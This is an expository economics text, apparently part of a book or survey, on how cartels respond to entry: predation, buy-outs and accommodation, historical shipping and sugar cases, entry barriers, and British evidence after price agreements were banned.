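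In the model, the cartel chooses its output first and the outsiders respond. A number λ describes how well the members coordinate. At λ = 1 they act as a single firm, and at λ = 0 they produce so much that the price falls to cost. The cartel sells 1/(1 + λ) of what a perfectly competitive market would sell, however many members it has, so a newcomer that joins the cartel leaves the price unchanged, while one that stays outside lowers it.

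Suppose λ is 0.4 and the entry cost is 0.8% of what a monopolist would earn. If the industry has nine firms and nobody else can enter, all nine join the cartel, and they sell 71% of the competitive quantity. A tenth firm would do better outside the cartel. If entry is free, the industry grows to twenty-two firms, with seventeen in the cartel and five outside it. Sales rise to 95% of the competitive quantity, and the gap between price and cost shrinks by five-sixths.

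von Auer and Pham treat this as a large gain, but their measure of welfare leaves out what the new firms spend on entry. On their own numbers, the entry costs of the thirteen newcomers use up about two-thirds of the gain. Free entry still leaves society better off here, because the five outsiders bring down the price. The eight newcomers that join the cartel do nothing for buyers.

They then ask whether an antitrust authority could improve matters further by making it harder for cartel members to coordinate. The table shows the results for their example, and its last column deducts entry costs. In the table, the maximum is the combined gain to buyers and firms if the price equalled cost and entry cost nothing.

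| Coordination (λ) | Members | Outsiders | Sales (% of competitive quantity) | Gain to society after entry costs (% of maximum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, entry closed | 9 | 0 | 71 | 88 |
| 1 (perfect) | 12 | 9 | 95 | 91 |
| 0.4 | 17 | 5 | 95 | 91 |
| 0.14 | 28 | 0 | 88 | 87 |
| 0.10 | 39 | 0 | 91 | 84 |
| 0.05 (same as Cournot) | 21 | 0 | 95 | 91 |

Total sales can fall when a cartel's members coordinate less well. The members produce more and the price falls, which hurts outsiders more than members. Some outsiders then join the cartel, and the cartel's output rises by less than the outsiders' output falls. Total sales are lowest when the last outsider has joined.

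The number of firms peaks at thirty-nine, when coordination is weaker still. This cartel sells much more than the protected cartel of nine, but its members' combined entry costs are so high that society is worse off. The number of firms falls back to twenty-one only if coordination breaks down almost completely.

Fines also have little effect in this model. As the expected fine rises, the number of outsiders moves back and forth between four and five, and sales stay between 94% and 96% of the competitive quantity. Von Auer and Pham conclude that keeping markets open is very effective and that the other two policies add little.

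That conclusion applies to markets where entry is already free. If the cartel of nine were protected from entry, making its members behave as independent Cournot firms would raise sales from 71% to 90% of the competitive quantity. The model also fixes λ in advance, so new members do not make the cartel harder to hold together. In practice they probably would, and existing members would have reason to resist newcomers long before there were thirty-nine.

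## What do cartels do when a new firm arrives?

Each firm that joins a cartel takes a share of the profit from the existing members, so they have to decide how much keeping it out is worth to them. They can admit the newcomer (accommodation), sell at very low prices until it leaves (predation), or buy it. They can also combine these responses. In the shipping cases described below, more than half of the lines that faced a price war eventually joined the cartel that had fought them.

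### Admit, fight or buy

In the earlier example, five colluding firms choose quantities and share €120 million a year. At a discount factor of 0.9, each firm's place in the cartel is worth €240 million. A sixth firm has just spent €100 million to enter. If the members fight the entrant, they sell at cost, so nobody earns anything until it leaves. If they buy the entrant, they split the purchase price equally and close it down.

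| Response | Value to each of the five (€ million) | Newcomer's gain after its entry cost (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Admit it as an equal | 200 | +100 |
| Fight for one year, after which it leaves | 216 | −100 |
| Buy it for €200 million | 200 | +100 |
| Buy it for €50 million | 230 | −50 |

Admitting the new firm costs each existing member €40 million, provided that six firms can still collude. It also shows other outsiders that entry is profitable, and if the cartel grew to twelve firms, a place in it would be worth only €100 million.

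A one-year war costs each member €24 million. Fighting a single newcomer is better than admitting it if the war lasts less than about 21 months. But if admitting the sixth firm would immediately bring in six more, a war of up to eight years is better than admitting it. Most of the value of a war can therefore come from deterring firms that have not yet entered. The members get none of this value if the newcomer refuses to leave.

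The price of a buy-out depends on what the newcomer expects to happen if it refuses. If it expects to be admitted to the cartel, it will want about €200 million, and the members gain nothing by buying it. If it expects a long fight, it may accept €50 million, because it cannot recover what it spent on entry. A reputation for fighting therefore lets a cartel buy its rivals cheaply, while a reputation for generosity encourages outsiders to build plants just to sell them.

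A cartel's best response also depends on what else the newcomer could do with its equipment. In *Predation and its rate of return*, a study of American sugar refining, Genesove and Mullin (2006) compare three industries. British shipping cartels could drive entrants out because a ship can move to another route. The American railway cartel of the 1880s had to give entrants a share of the traffic because track cannot be moved. The dominant sugar company bought its rivals' refineries because a refinery had almost no other use and would go on refining under a new owner if the first one failed.

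### Making the threat believable

Incumbents that threaten to give up collusion for good would regret carrying out the threat. Harrington's 1989 paper, *Collusion and Predation under (Almost) Free Entry*, describes a less costly threat, in which the incumbents fight until the newcomer leaves and then collude again.

In the price-setting case, the argument is that all the incumbents cut their price to cost when a firm enters. None of them can gain by raising its own price, because it would sell nothing. The newcomer also earns nothing, and loses money if it has any running costs, so it leaves. The incumbents then return to the collusive price, which rewards them for having cut it. An outsider that foresees this will not pay even a small entry cost. But entry must cost something, or outsiders would lose nothing by trying repeatedly.

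The incumbents must respond quickly enough to prevent hit-and-run entry, and the newcomer must believe that the price war will last as long as it stays. Rey, Spiegel and Stahl (2022), in *A Dynamic Model of Predation*, study a single incumbent that faces one potential entrant after another. If an entrant expects the incumbent to give in soon, it may wait out the low prices, which makes fighting pointless. If it expects the incumbent to keep fighting, it leaves at once, and the incumbent loses little by fighting. Both expectations can be self-fulfilling in the same market, so costs and demand alone may not determine whether a threat works.

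A price war can deter entry even if the newcomer stays in the market. Stenbacka (1990), in *Collusion in Dynamic Oligopolies in the Presence of Entry Threats*, proves that sufficiently patient firms can sustain some collusion with arbitrarily small barriers to entry by using the most severe punishments that treat all firms alike.

In the example with five incumbents, such a punishment could require all six firms to sell so far below cost that each loses €180 million in the year the sixth enters. From the next year, they collude as equals and each earns €20 million a year, which is worth €180 million at the time of entry. This only offsets the initial loss, so a place in the cartel is worth nothing to the newcomer. The incumbents take part because the punishment starts again if any firm refuses.

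The incumbents must be patient, because they would accept such losses only for the sake of future profit. This punishment would cost the six firms €1.08 billion, nine times what the industry earns in a year. With an entry cost of €100 million, a loss of €80 million each would be enough, because it would reduce the value of a place to the entry cost. Collusion can survive even when entry costs are very low, but lower entry costs require a harsher threat.

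### When firms can go bankrupt

These models assume that incumbents can always afford to fight and will collude again afterwards. In Wiseman's (2017) *When Does Predation Dominate Collusion?*, a firm that earns too little for too long goes bankrupt and never returns. Each firm's financial strength rises and falls partly by chance, and everyone can see it. Any firm can start a price war in the hope of being the only survivor.

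Suppose two firms share €120 million a year equally, and one is now much stronger than the other. If the stronger firm starts a price war, it has a 70% chance of winning and then earning the whole €120 million every year. That is worth an average of €84 million a year, compared with the €60 million it gets by sharing. Because the firm is very patient, the losses during the war hardly matter.

The weaker firm could offer the stronger one a larger share to avoid a fight, but their positions will eventually reverse, and it will then no longer want to keep its promise. The stronger firm knows this, so it attacks while it still has the advantage.

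Adding up what the firms can demand leads to the same conclusion. If they keep the peace, each will at some point be strong enough to start a war worth €84 million a year to it. A very patient firm can wait for that moment, so it will keep the peace only if doing so earns it at least €84 million a year. Together the two firms would need €168 million a year, but the industry earns only €120 million.

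Wiseman proves a version of this for any number of firms. Very patient firms can't collude if the best chance any firm will have of winning a price war, multiplied by the monopoly profit, exceeds an equal share of the collusive profit. Instead, a price war starts almost immediately and continues until at most one firm is left. This reverses the usual result that patience helps collusion.

The result does not apply if the firms earn much more together than one could earn alone. In one of Wiseman's examples, two firms sell different products to customers with different tastes. Together they earn twice as much as a monopolist selling only one of the products, so neither has any reason to ruin the other. With less patient firms, collusion may last if the financially stronger firm gets a larger share of the profit. In another of Wiseman's examples, collusion between two firms fails if they share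 the profit equally but works if whichever firm is stronger gets 90%.

Some historical price wars did end this way. In the 1820s, the Union Line, run by Cornelius Vanderbilt, fought a rival for steamboat passengers between New Jersey and Manhattan. At one point it charged nothing and gave passengers a free dinner. The rival, which had much less money, collapsed.

So far we have assumed that no new firms can enter. Wiseman finds that if they can enter at a small cost, collusion may become possible again, for two reasons.

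A group of firms can deter a challenger that a single firm could not. If all firms are equally strong, a challenger has about an even chance of outlasting one incumbent, but only about one chance in ten of outlasting nine that fight together. A monopolist that has just won a price war is therefore an attractive target for new entrants.

The threat of entry also gives members less reason to fight each other. In Wiseman's equilibrium, the cartel accepts newcomers until it reaches a certain size, then fights any further entrant until the entrant goes bankrupt. It treats any member that starts a price war the same way. If entry were impossible, a member that defeated all the others would keep the whole market forever, but with entry its monopoly would be short because new firms would soon arrive.

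The possibility of entry does not guarantee collusion, because the same model also has equilibria with lower prices. The collusive equilibrium keeps out all further entrants only if firms are patient enough. If firms are somewhat less patient, financially strong outsiders may still enter from time to time, a pattern Wiseman likens to that of the British shipping cartels.

### Which entrants the shipping cartels fought

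From the 1870s, British shipping lines openly formed cartels, known as conferences, to set freight rates and sailing schedules. No antitrust law prevented this. *Entry and Predation* (Scott Morton, 1997) collected 47 cases between 1879 and 1929 in which a line tried to enter a route controlled by one of these cartels. The routes ran between Britain and South Africa, India or the Far East. The evidence came mainly from company and port histories, along with contracts, letters and a government inquiry.

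The shipping cartels started price wars against entrants in 14 of the 47 cases. Scott Morton counted a case as a war if freight rates fell by more than 20%. A typical war lasted about three months and halved the rates to the ports that the entrant served. Sceptics of predation had argued that such wars would rarely be profitable, since high prices afterwards would attract another entrant. Predation would be harder still for a cartel, because its members would have to agree on who bore the losses.

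| Cartel's response | Cases | Entrant admitted | Entrant left | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price war | 14 | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| No price war | 33 | 28 | 4 | 1 |

The cartels admitted 36 of the 47 entrants, most of them without a war. The four entrants that left without a war made a deal in which each side withdrew from the other's territory.

Scott Morton estimates that, after allowing for other differences, an entering line less than five years old was about 36 percentage points more likely to face a war than an older one. Larger entrants and those on routes where trade was growing fast were less likely to face a war. Growth made it easier for the cartel to give a newcomer some sailings without taking any from its members.

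These results fit the "long purse" theory, in which firms fight rivals that are likely to run out of money first. Young lines had usually spent their capital on ships and had little cash in reserve. Their managers were often experienced, so ignorance of the business is a less likely explanation.

Scott Morton found little sign that the cartels fought to build a reputation. If they had, wars should have become more likely as memories of the last one faded, but the time since the last war made no clear difference. A reputation that never faded would produce the same result, though, and the data don't record firms that stayed away because they feared a war. The data also lack detailed costs, so it is unclear whether freight rates fell below cost. With only 14 wars, all the estimates are uncertain.

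Letters between cartel members show their intentions more directly. In 1903 the Strick Line was competing for cargo from Manchester to the Persian Gulf. Members of the Bombay conference agreed to quote very low rates until Strick's next ship had sailed, with the idea of "specially punishing Strick by making him take unremunerative rates."

The members disagreed about what to do next. One proposal was to let Strick sail to Bombay once a month if it gave up the Persian Gulf. Charles Cayzer of the Clan Line objected that this might suit the lines serving the Gulf but would not help those sailing from Liverpool to Bombay, and he wanted to keep fighting. Either choice would cost some members more than others, and Scott Morton found that cartels often settled such disputes with direct payments between members.

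The Clan Line had itself entered the Indian tea trade in 1882, and two established lines, P&O and British India, then paid it a total of £3,000 a year not to carry passengers. In 1886 it left the Calcutta conference to demand a larger share of the tea, and the other members conceded in 1887. A cartel that admits a firm may therefore have to give it more later.

Podolny and Scott Morton (1999), in *Social Status, Entry and Predation*, added entrant owners' social status to the shipping data and found that the cartels were 40% less likely to prey on entrants whose owners had high status. Such owners may have had more family money, which would again fit the long-purse theory. Cartel members may also have enjoyed these owners' company or expected them to keep to agreements.

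Further analysis by Podolny and Scott Morton supports the last explanation. Under this explanation, a cartel considers whether an entrant would be a reliable partner as well as whether it could survive a price war.

### What the sugar trust gained by fighting

The American sugar industry provides better evidence on the costs and gains of a price war. Eighteen refining firms with 80% of the industry's capacity merged in December 1887 to form the Sugar Trust, later the American Sugar Refining Company. A price war was probably easier for the trust than it would have been for a cartel, because a single firm does not have to persuade partners to fight or divide the losses among them.

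The price of refined sugar rose by 16% after the merger, and new firms soon entered. The trust fought two major price wars, each lasting about two years. The first came after the Californian sugar refiner Claus Spreckels entered in Philadelphia in December 1889, and the second came after the coffee roaster Arbuckle Brothers and the refiner Claus Doscher entered in 1898.

Genesove and Mullin used two tests to distinguish predation from ordinary competition in sugar refining. The first compared the price with marginal cost. Testimony and audits give a good idea of marginal cost because refining was simple and the refiners' costs were nearly the same. During both price wars, the price fell below marginal cost for weeks at a time. The second test used estimates of demand and each firm's capacity to predict the price under competition. During the second war, actual prices were usually below these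 predictions, even when the calculation ignored every cost except raw sugar.

The trust was sensitive to the cost of fighting. Because it was much larger than its rivals, it lost several dollars of profit for each dollar the entrants lost. It suspended the second price war for the summer of 1899, when fruit canning increased demand and fighting would have cost it more. Genesove and Mullin estimate that the trust was willing to give up to about $4 of its own profit to reduce the entrants' profit by $1.

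This also explains why it tolerated small entrants. Five small firms entered between the two wars without provoking one immediately.

Fighting benefited the trust mainly by letting it buy rivals cheaply. The second war cost it $21.1 million in lost profit. When the war ended, the trust's president took control of Doscher's refinery and two others, whose owners received guaranteed dividends of about $424,000 a year. Without the war, the owners could have expected between $1.4 million and $4.5 million a year in profit, depending on how strong they thought competition would be.

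On these figures, the savings gave the trust a yearly return of 4.4% to 19.3% on its losses. The low estimate is probably too low, because it assumes that the rivals expected thin margins without a war but measures the trust's losses as if margins would have been high.

The first price war cost the trust $12.2 million and returned about 19.5%, partly through deception. By mid-1891 the trust's president had bought 45% of Spreckels's Philadelphia refinery. The trust still wanted to buy three independent refiners in the city, so it kept the deal secret and resumed the price war that autumn. The three sold in early 1892, thinking Spreckels was still a serious competitor. The trust then had 95% of the refining capacity in the eastern United States, and within a month the margin between refined and raw sugar prices had more than tripled.

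Fighting may also have discouraged later entrants. After the second war, rivals added capacity at a little over half the earlier rate. Genesove and Mullin calculate that this slowdown would not have justified the war unless the trust also gained control of the refineries it bought. They think its reputation for fighting helped lower the prices it paid for them. But two wars are too few to show that the reputation grew with each one.

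Most of the entrants made money despite the price wars. Spreckels earned about 18% a year on his investment, mainly because the trust paid him well to leave Philadelphia. The original National refinery, which opened in 1894, earned over 28% a year because it had almost five good years before the second war. Arbuckle Brothers refused to sell and earned about 12%. Doscher, who faced a price war immediately and sold out, lost money.

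Outsiders could therefore reasonably hope to profit from entering, even though the trust sometimes fought entrants. One of them, Adolph Segal, sold the trust a new refinery before it had produced any sugar, for at least $50,000 more than it had cost to build. The refinery reportedly lacked an adequate water supply and never operated. Segal began building another in 1901 but went bankrupt before finishing it.

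## Which entry barriers keep collusion going?

The Sugar Trust had to fight its rivals or buy them because a coffee roaster could afford to build a refinery. Where entry is harder, colluding firms can keep prices up without doing either. A barrier to entry is anything that keeps outsiders out of an industry even though the firms already in it earn high profits. Some barriers come from technology or nature and would exist even if the firms competed, while cartels create others.

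### Barriers that exist anyway

The size of an efficient plant is often the main obstacle. If a plant must supply a fifth of the market to keep its costs down, a newcomer has to invest heavily, and its output may push down the price that attracted it. Scarce inputs can also keep newcomers out. Few places have diamonds worth mining, which helps explain why the largest diamond company still had 80% of the market in 1994, more than a century after holding nearly all of it. An outsider may also lack know-how that established firms gained through years of production.

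Collusion seems to be more common where plants are expensive. In 1958, many British manufacturing industries had price agreements. Figures in *Price Competition and Market Structure* (Symeonidis, 1999) imply that the typical plant in those industries had about 2.3 times as much capital as the typical plant in industries without agreements. But the reason may be that firms with high fixed costs have more to fear from a price war, rather than that expensive plants deter entry.

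Levenstein and Suslow's survey of cartel research, *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006), mentions an American study that found that firms convicted of price-fixing were less likely than other firms to come from industries with high entry barriers. This may be because very high barriers leave so few firms that they can collude tacitly, without an agreement for prosecutors to find.

### Why the cost has to be sunk

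An expensive asset deters entry only if the newcomer could not get its money back. Polo shows this with a hit-and-run entrant that stays for one period and then sells its equipment. If the equipment lasts t periods and a period's use costs f, it costs tf to buy. If the firm can recover a fraction α of the remaining value when it leaves, its single period in the market costs

f[α + t(1 − α)].

When α is 1, this equals f, the same amount an established firm pays. When α is 0, the newcomer loses the whole purchase price.

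Suppose an aircraft and a specialised chemical plant each cost €100 million and last ten years. The aircraft can be resold for 95% of its remaining value, but the plant for only 10% because nobody can use it for anything else. In either market, an entrant that undercut the colluding firms for a year would earn €30 million before the cost of the equipment.

| € million | Aircraft | Chemical plant |
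|---|---|---|
| Purchase price | 100 | 100 |
| Value left after one year's use | 90 | 90 |
| Resale price | 85.5 | 9 |
| Cost of one year in the market | 14.5 | 91 |
| Gain or loss from entering for a year | +15.5 | −61 |

Colluding firms may cut their prices when a newcomer arrives. A newcomer that bought an aircraft can then sell it and leave with most of its money, so entry is less risky than it would be with an equally expensive asset that can't be resold. A firm that was certain to stay for ten years would pay the same for either asset.

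This reasoning influenced the deregulation of American airlines in the late 1970s. Until then, an airline needed federal permission to fly a route between states, so the licensing law was a barrier to entry. Reformers expected that without it, even a route with a single airline would have low fares, because others could fly in whenever fares rose. Airlines could lease aircraft or move them between routes, and airports supplied services such as check-in.

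Entry was still difficult, although a new airline could easily get aircraft. Polo explains that the established airlines kept their take-off and landing slots, including the most profitable ones at peak hours, so newcomers could not get good slots. The established airlines also reorganised their routes around large hubs and, after some early turbulence, were able to keep new rivals out of their main hubs.

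Sunk costs discourage entry, but they also make a newcomer that has already paid them harder to drive out, as the railway cartel and the Sugar Trust found.

### Barriers that cartels build

According to Levenstein and Suslow, the most successful cartels rely on existing barriers and also try to create new ones. Many of their methods make it harder for a newcomer to reach customers.

A loyalty contract gives a discount to customers who buy only from the cartel. Suppose a customer needs 100 units a year at €10 each, and the cartel offers 10% off everything if the customer buys nothing elsewhere. The customer then pays €900. A newcomer can supply only 20 units in its first year. If the customer buys these, it must pay the cartel the full price for the other 80, which costs €800. The newcomer therefore has to charge less than €100 for its 20 units, or less than €5 each, which is a discount of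 more than 50% to compete with the cartel's 10%.

American shipping cartels used loyalty contracts in the 1950s and 1960s. One study in the survey found that being able to use these contracts raised the shipping companies' stock market value. Another reached a similar conclusion about American Tobacco, which used such contracts around 1900.

A cartel can also control distribution through a joint sales agency, which sells the output of all its members. The agency can refuse to supply distributors that handle an outsider's goods. Seven of the nineteen industries that Levenstein and Suslow examined closely had a joint sales agency, including bromine, diamonds, potash and European steel. Most of these cartels were among the more successful, but this doesn't show how much excluding outsiders contributed to their success, because a joint agency also prevents members from secretly cutting their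 prices.

Large customers may accept a cartel's high price, and help to keep out a cheaper supplier, if their smaller competitors pay even more. The German steel cartel gave domestic steel finishers rebates on steel for exports, and the makers of graphite electrodes, which steelworks use to melt scrap, gave discounts to large buyers in the 1990s.

Customers can also become entrants. Drug companies that bought bromine tried to produce their own, and some buyers of potash did the same. Controlling distribution gives a cartel little protection against such entrants, since they already have a use for the product.

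Patent pools can keep out even a firm with willing customers. Members of a pool combine their patents and can license each other while refusing outsiders. In the Hartford-Empire case of 1945, the US Supreme Court described a pool that covered machinery for making glass containers. By 1938, 94% of the American containers made with such machinery were produced under the pool's licences. The licences often limited what kinds of container a firm could make, and sometimes how many.

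Other cartels have asked governments for help. Producers of citric acid sought anti-dumping duties, which governments charge on imports they judge unfairly cheap. The potash industry obtained export tariffs, but these did not stop firms from rushing to sink new mines for a share of the quotas.

A cartel may achieve little if entry is naturally easy. In the nineteenth century, American salt producers formed the country's first known price-fixing cartel. They and their successors tried output limits and exclusive territories, and some state regulators helped them. Levenstein and Suslow report that every agreement collapsed within a year or two because the barriers to entry were still too low. American distillers had the same problem later in the century.

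### Costs that grow with the market

If the cost of entry does not depend on the size of the market, as assumed so far, a larger market has room for more firms. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), Sutton asked why some large markets nevertheless have only a few firms.

Sutton distinguished two kinds of sunk cost. Technology determines exogenous sunk costs, such as the cost of building the smallest efficient plant. Endogenous sunk costs are what firms choose to spend to win customers, mainly on advertising and research. In a larger market, a better product earns more, so firms spend more to develop it. A newcomer has to match that spending, so the cost of entry rises with the size of the market.

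Polo presents a simple version of this argument for advertising, and it works equally well for research that improves a product. Let M be the industry's total yearly profit before research and other fixed costs. The price is fixed, so firms compete only through research. If firm i spends Aᵢ a year, its share of the market is

Aᵢ^γ / (A₁^γ + … + Aₙ^γ),

where γ measures how strongly customers respond to research. When n identical firms each choose the most profitable amount, they spend

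A = γM(n − 1)/n².

Each firm's share of M is M/n. Research spending uses up this entire share once γ(n − 1)/n reaches 1, so if γ is greater than 1, there can be at most γ/(γ − 1) firms. This limit does not depend on M because a larger market increases profit and research spending in the same proportion.

If γ is 1.25, the limit is five firms. If each firm also has an exogenous entry cost of €10 million a year, a fifth firm would have nothing left to pay it, so at most four can survive.

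| Industry profit before fixed costs, M (€ million a year) | Firms if there is no research | Firms if they compete in research |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 4 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 4 |

If customers respond only weakly to research (γ is 1 or less), the limit disappears and the number of firms grows with the market as usual. Endogenous sunk costs therefore keep an industry concentrated only when customers readily switch to the firm that spends more.

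Robinson and Chiang (1996), in *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?*, tested several of Sutton's predictions and found support for most of them. Minimum concentration was lower in markets with exogenous sunk costs, and fell faster there as markets grew. Symeonidis found a similar difference in British data. His estimates imply that doubling a market's size reduced the five largest firms' share of sales by about 5 percentage points in industries with little advertising or research. He found no such effect in research-intensive industries, except those that also advertised heavily.

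### Agreeing on price or on research

The effect of a pact depends on whether it leaves firms free to compete in research. In the industry above, with M at €1,000 million, each of the four firms spends €234 million a year on research and has about €6 million left after all its costs.

Suppose the four firms agree to raise the price and this doubles M to €2,000 million. Each firm can now earn twice as much from a given increase in its market share, so it doubles its research to €469 million. Most of the additional profit goes into research, and each firm ends up with only €21 million. There is still no room for a fifth firm, because the members' rivalry in research makes entry more expensive. In the earlier example, where the entry cost was fixed, collusion on price supported fifty firms instead of ten.

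Now suppose the firms leave the price alone and agree to cut research spending to a limit of a per firm. If newcomers join the agreement and follow the same limit, each firm's yearly costs are a plus the exogenous entry cost F, so the industry has room for M/(a + F) firms.

| Research per firm (€ million a year) | Profit of each firm while there are four (€ million a year) | Number of firms once entry is free |
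|---|---|---|
| 234 (no pact) | 6 | 4 |
| 117 (half as much) | 123 | 7 |
| 59 (a quarter as much) | 181 | 14 |

The pact is very profitable at first because the members save most of what they were spending to take customers from each other. But that spending also made entry unprofitable. Once the members agree to stop it, they no longer raise the barrier that protected them, so the number of firms again grows with the market.

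An outsider that ignores the pact can do even better. If the four members have halved their research and do not respond when a fifth firm enters, the entrant earns the most by spending about €310 million a year on research, nearly three times as much as each member. It would then take 46% of the market and make a profit of about €137 million a year. If the members had kept spending €234 million each, the entrant could not have made a profit at any level of research.

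The members might restart their research when they saw the newcomer coming. This would deter the newcomer if the members could catch up quickly, but research often takes years to produce anything. Even without new research, some of the barrier would remain after the pact began, because newcomers would still have to match what the members already knew, and patents might prevent them from doing so for some time. The model leaves this out because it treats research as a yearly expense whose benefits last only a year.

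Levenstein and Suslow mention a suggestion by the economist Jonathan Baker that established firms in cartelised industries are less likely than newcomers to adopt innovations. Outsiders then have two reasons to enter: the high price and the profitable ideas that the cartel has neglected.

### What happened when Britain ended its price agreements

In the mid-1950s, nearly half of British manufacturing was subject to agreements that significantly restricted competition. These agreements were legal but unenforceable in court. The Restrictive Trade Practices Act of 1956 required firms to register them and to abandon any they could not justify, usually before a new court. According to a 2003 review of Symeonidis's book *The Effects of Competition*, firms had registered 2,240 agreements by the end of 1959. The court rejected the first ones it heard that year, and most of the other cartels then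 abandoned theirs voluntarily.

If entry had been free, high prices should have allowed more firms to survive, and some of them should have disappeared once prices fell. If strong barriers had protected the cartels, their members would have earned more than they needed to stay in business, so competition would have reduced their profits without forcing many of them out.

Symeonidis's 1999 study followed 291 industries between 1958 and 1977, with 1,265 observations. It compared industries that lost their agreements with others that never had significant ones, and measured concentration by the five largest firms' share of sales. Between 1958 and 1975, this share rose by 14.7 percentage points in the affected industries and by 7.4 points in the others.

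Part of that gap had other causes, such as differences in market growth. After allowing for these, Symeonidis estimates that the end of the agreements raised the five largest firms' share by about 6 percentage points in industries with little advertising or research. Most of the increase came by 1968. The increase took time because many cartels at first replaced their price agreements with agreements to exchange information about prices, which often had much the same effect.

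He made separate estimates for industries that typically spent more than 1% of sales on advertising or research. The ranges in the table are based on his standard errors. Some industries belong to both of the last two groups.

| Type of industry | Industries | Industries that lost agreements | Rise in the five largest firms' share (points) | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little advertising or research | 155 | 38 | 5.3 | 1 to 9.5 |
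| Advertising-intensive | 73 | 10 | 5.6 | 0 to 11.5 |
| Research-intensive | 87 | 10 | 7.5 | 1 to 14 |

Theory gives no clear prediction for the last two groups. When prices fall, winning a customer is worth less, so firms may cut advertising and research, which lowers their costs and could leave room for as many firms as before. In practice, concentration seems to have risen at least as much as in other industries, though ten affected industries are too few to measure the difference. Levenstein and Suslow report from Symeonidis's book that advertising fell only slightly after the agreements ended and that the number of innovations in research-intensive industries did not change, which may help explain this pattern.

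The British agreements generally did not limit research. The test therefore shows what happened when firms stopped colluding on price, but provides no direct evidence about agreements that do limit research.

Earlier studies of the same law disagreed. One found that concentration rose faster in industries that lost their agreements, but slower market growth in those industries could also explain the difference. Another covered only about thirty industries and found no effect on mergers. Symeonidis could allow for market growth and had a much larger sample.

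A more serious objection is that cartels do not form at random, so the affected industries might have changed differently even without the law. *Unprofitable Cartels* (Symeonidis, 2024) addresses this with data on 93 industries, 38 of which lost their agreements. Between 1954 and 1958, before the law had much effect, the number of firms fell by about 13% in the affected industries and 14% in the others. Profit margins also changed in almost the same way in both groups. By 1973, the end of the agreements had reduced the number of firms by about 15–20% but had no clear lasting effect on margins. This is what we would expect if entry had already eroded most of the cartels' profits.

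British firms may have merged to get high prices back, rather than because fewer firms could stay profitable under competition. Levenstein and Suslow point out that a law against price-fixing gives firms a reason to merge, because a merged firm may legally set one price for all its factories. Concentration also rose in the United States after Congress banned price-fixing in 1890.

Symeonidis's 2024 study found that margins fell more in the affected industries that lost fewer firms. His estimates imply that the margin would have been about 3.3 percentage points lower in an industry that lost no firms than in one that lost 40% of them. He found no such relationship in industries that had never colluded. He takes the pattern as a sign that entry barriers had protected the industries that lost few firms but not those that lost many, although mergers that restored high prices could also produce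 it.

The history of individual cartels better supports his interpretation. Most British trade associations let new firms join. Government investigators looked at fourteen of the most restrictive industries in the 1950s and found evidence of restricted membership in only four. In two industries that did restrict entry, the restrictions later ended.

Battery makers had refused to supply customers who also bought from outsiders. They gradually gave up this rule and their fixed prices, and competition became intense by the mid-1960s. Although profits were falling, the number of firms making car batteries rose from 11 in 1963 to 16 in 1968. It was back to 11 in 1973.

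In wallpaper, one company had about 70% of the market in 1958. It and its partners gave distributors quantity discounts and required them to buy only from the cartel. As these restrictions disappeared, the chemical company ICI and several smaller firms entered, even though sales were growing slowly. The five largest firms' share fell from 95% in the early 1960s to 74% in 1975, while profit margins fell from about 25% to 20% of sales. Mergers to restore high prices would have raised concentration, so they cannot explain these changes. The cartel's terms for distributors had apparently kept out firms that could otherwise have made wallpaper at a profit.

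## How often does entry bring a cartel down?

Entry ended about a third of the cartel episodes that researchers have studied in depth, but fewer than a tenth of the international cartels that American and European authorities have convicted since 1990. Some of that difference is probably due to prosecutors, who now break up cartels that outsiders might otherwise have undermined. The figures also differ because researchers select cartels differently and disagree about what counts as the cause of a breakdown.

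### How long cartels last

The 2006 survey by Levenstein and Suslow draws on nine samples of cartels and case studies of nineteen industries. The samples include cartels that American prosecutors took to court, legal international cartels, and export cartels that the United States and Japan allowed. The case studies cover fifty episodes of collusion in industries ranging from Swedish beer to diamonds.

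The average life of a cartel ranges from 3.7 years in one sample to ten in another, and the typical figure in the survey is about five. In most of the samples, around half of the cartels ended within five years, but between 12% and 37% lasted ten years or more. Among 42 international cartels from the 1990s, many lasted only a year, about twice as many lasted four to six years, and a few lasted around twenty. In the nineteen industries, the median is six years but the average is fourteen, mainly because of a few very durable cartels such as De Beers in diamonds, which went a century without a breakdown.

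These numbers depend on when a researcher decides that a cartel has ended. If prices collapse for a year and then recover, one researcher may count two short cartels and another a single long one. Even a cartel's members may not know whether it has ended. The makers of organic peroxides, a group of industrial chemicals, quarrelled around 1992. Two of them later told the European Commission that one cartel had ended then and another had begun, while a third described this as a difficult period in a continuing agreement.

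### What ended them

Four of the samples, all of international cartels, record causes of breakdown. Paul Eckbo assembled two of them, and James Griffin and Valerie Suslow assembled one each. The table compares them with the nineteen industries. Most of the breakdowns not attributed to entry followed wars or government action. Griffin gave some cartels more than one cause.

| Sample | Episodes | Cheating and disagreement (%) | Entry and substitutes (%) |
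|---|---|---|---|
| Eckbo, first sample | 23 | 44 | 26 |
| Eckbo, second sample | 29 | 59 | 41 |
| Griffin | 54 | 33 | 33 |
| Suslow | 71 | 24 | 16 |
| Nineteen industries | 50 | about a third | just over a third |

Levenstein and Suslow conclude that entry and the need to adjust to change trouble cartels more than cheating does. Their evidence comes from the nineteen industries, where cheating ended only three episodes and disputes over the terms of the agreement ended about a quarter. The other samples put cheating and disputes in one category, which ended at least as many cartels as entry did in each sample. If we combine the two causes in the nineteen industries as well, members' conflicts and outsiders ended about the same number of episodes. If we exclude breakdowns caused by wars and governments, entry and substitutes account for roughly two-fifths to a half of the rest in every row.

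Cheating is still worth separating from disputes because a cartel can do a lot about cheating. In the citric acid cartel, a firm that sold more than its quota had to buy the following year from a member that had sold less than its own. American sugar refiners met weekly in the 1920s and 1930s, and a firm accused of breaking the rules could try to prove its innocence. When members did cheat, the others usually ignored or matched it without starting a price war.

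Such arrangements do nothing about firms outside the cartel, and they have to change whenever the market does. Suslow found that unpredictable demand shortened the lives of cartels between the world wars, and that it mattered more than the industry's structure or the cartel's organisation. A new firm also forces members to renegotiate. If the cartel invited an entrant to join but could not agree on new quotas, the survey recorded the breakdown as a bargaining problem. Some of the quarter attributed to bargaining may therefore have begun with entry.

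Members often get better at bargaining with practice. Swedish brewers spent a decade in largely unsuccessful talks before they formed a cartel in 1894, and the one they formed in 1906 lasted fifty years. But the danger from entry grows with time, because outsiders have longer to respond to the cartel's high price. We therefore expect disputes to end more of the young cartels and entry to end more of the old ones.

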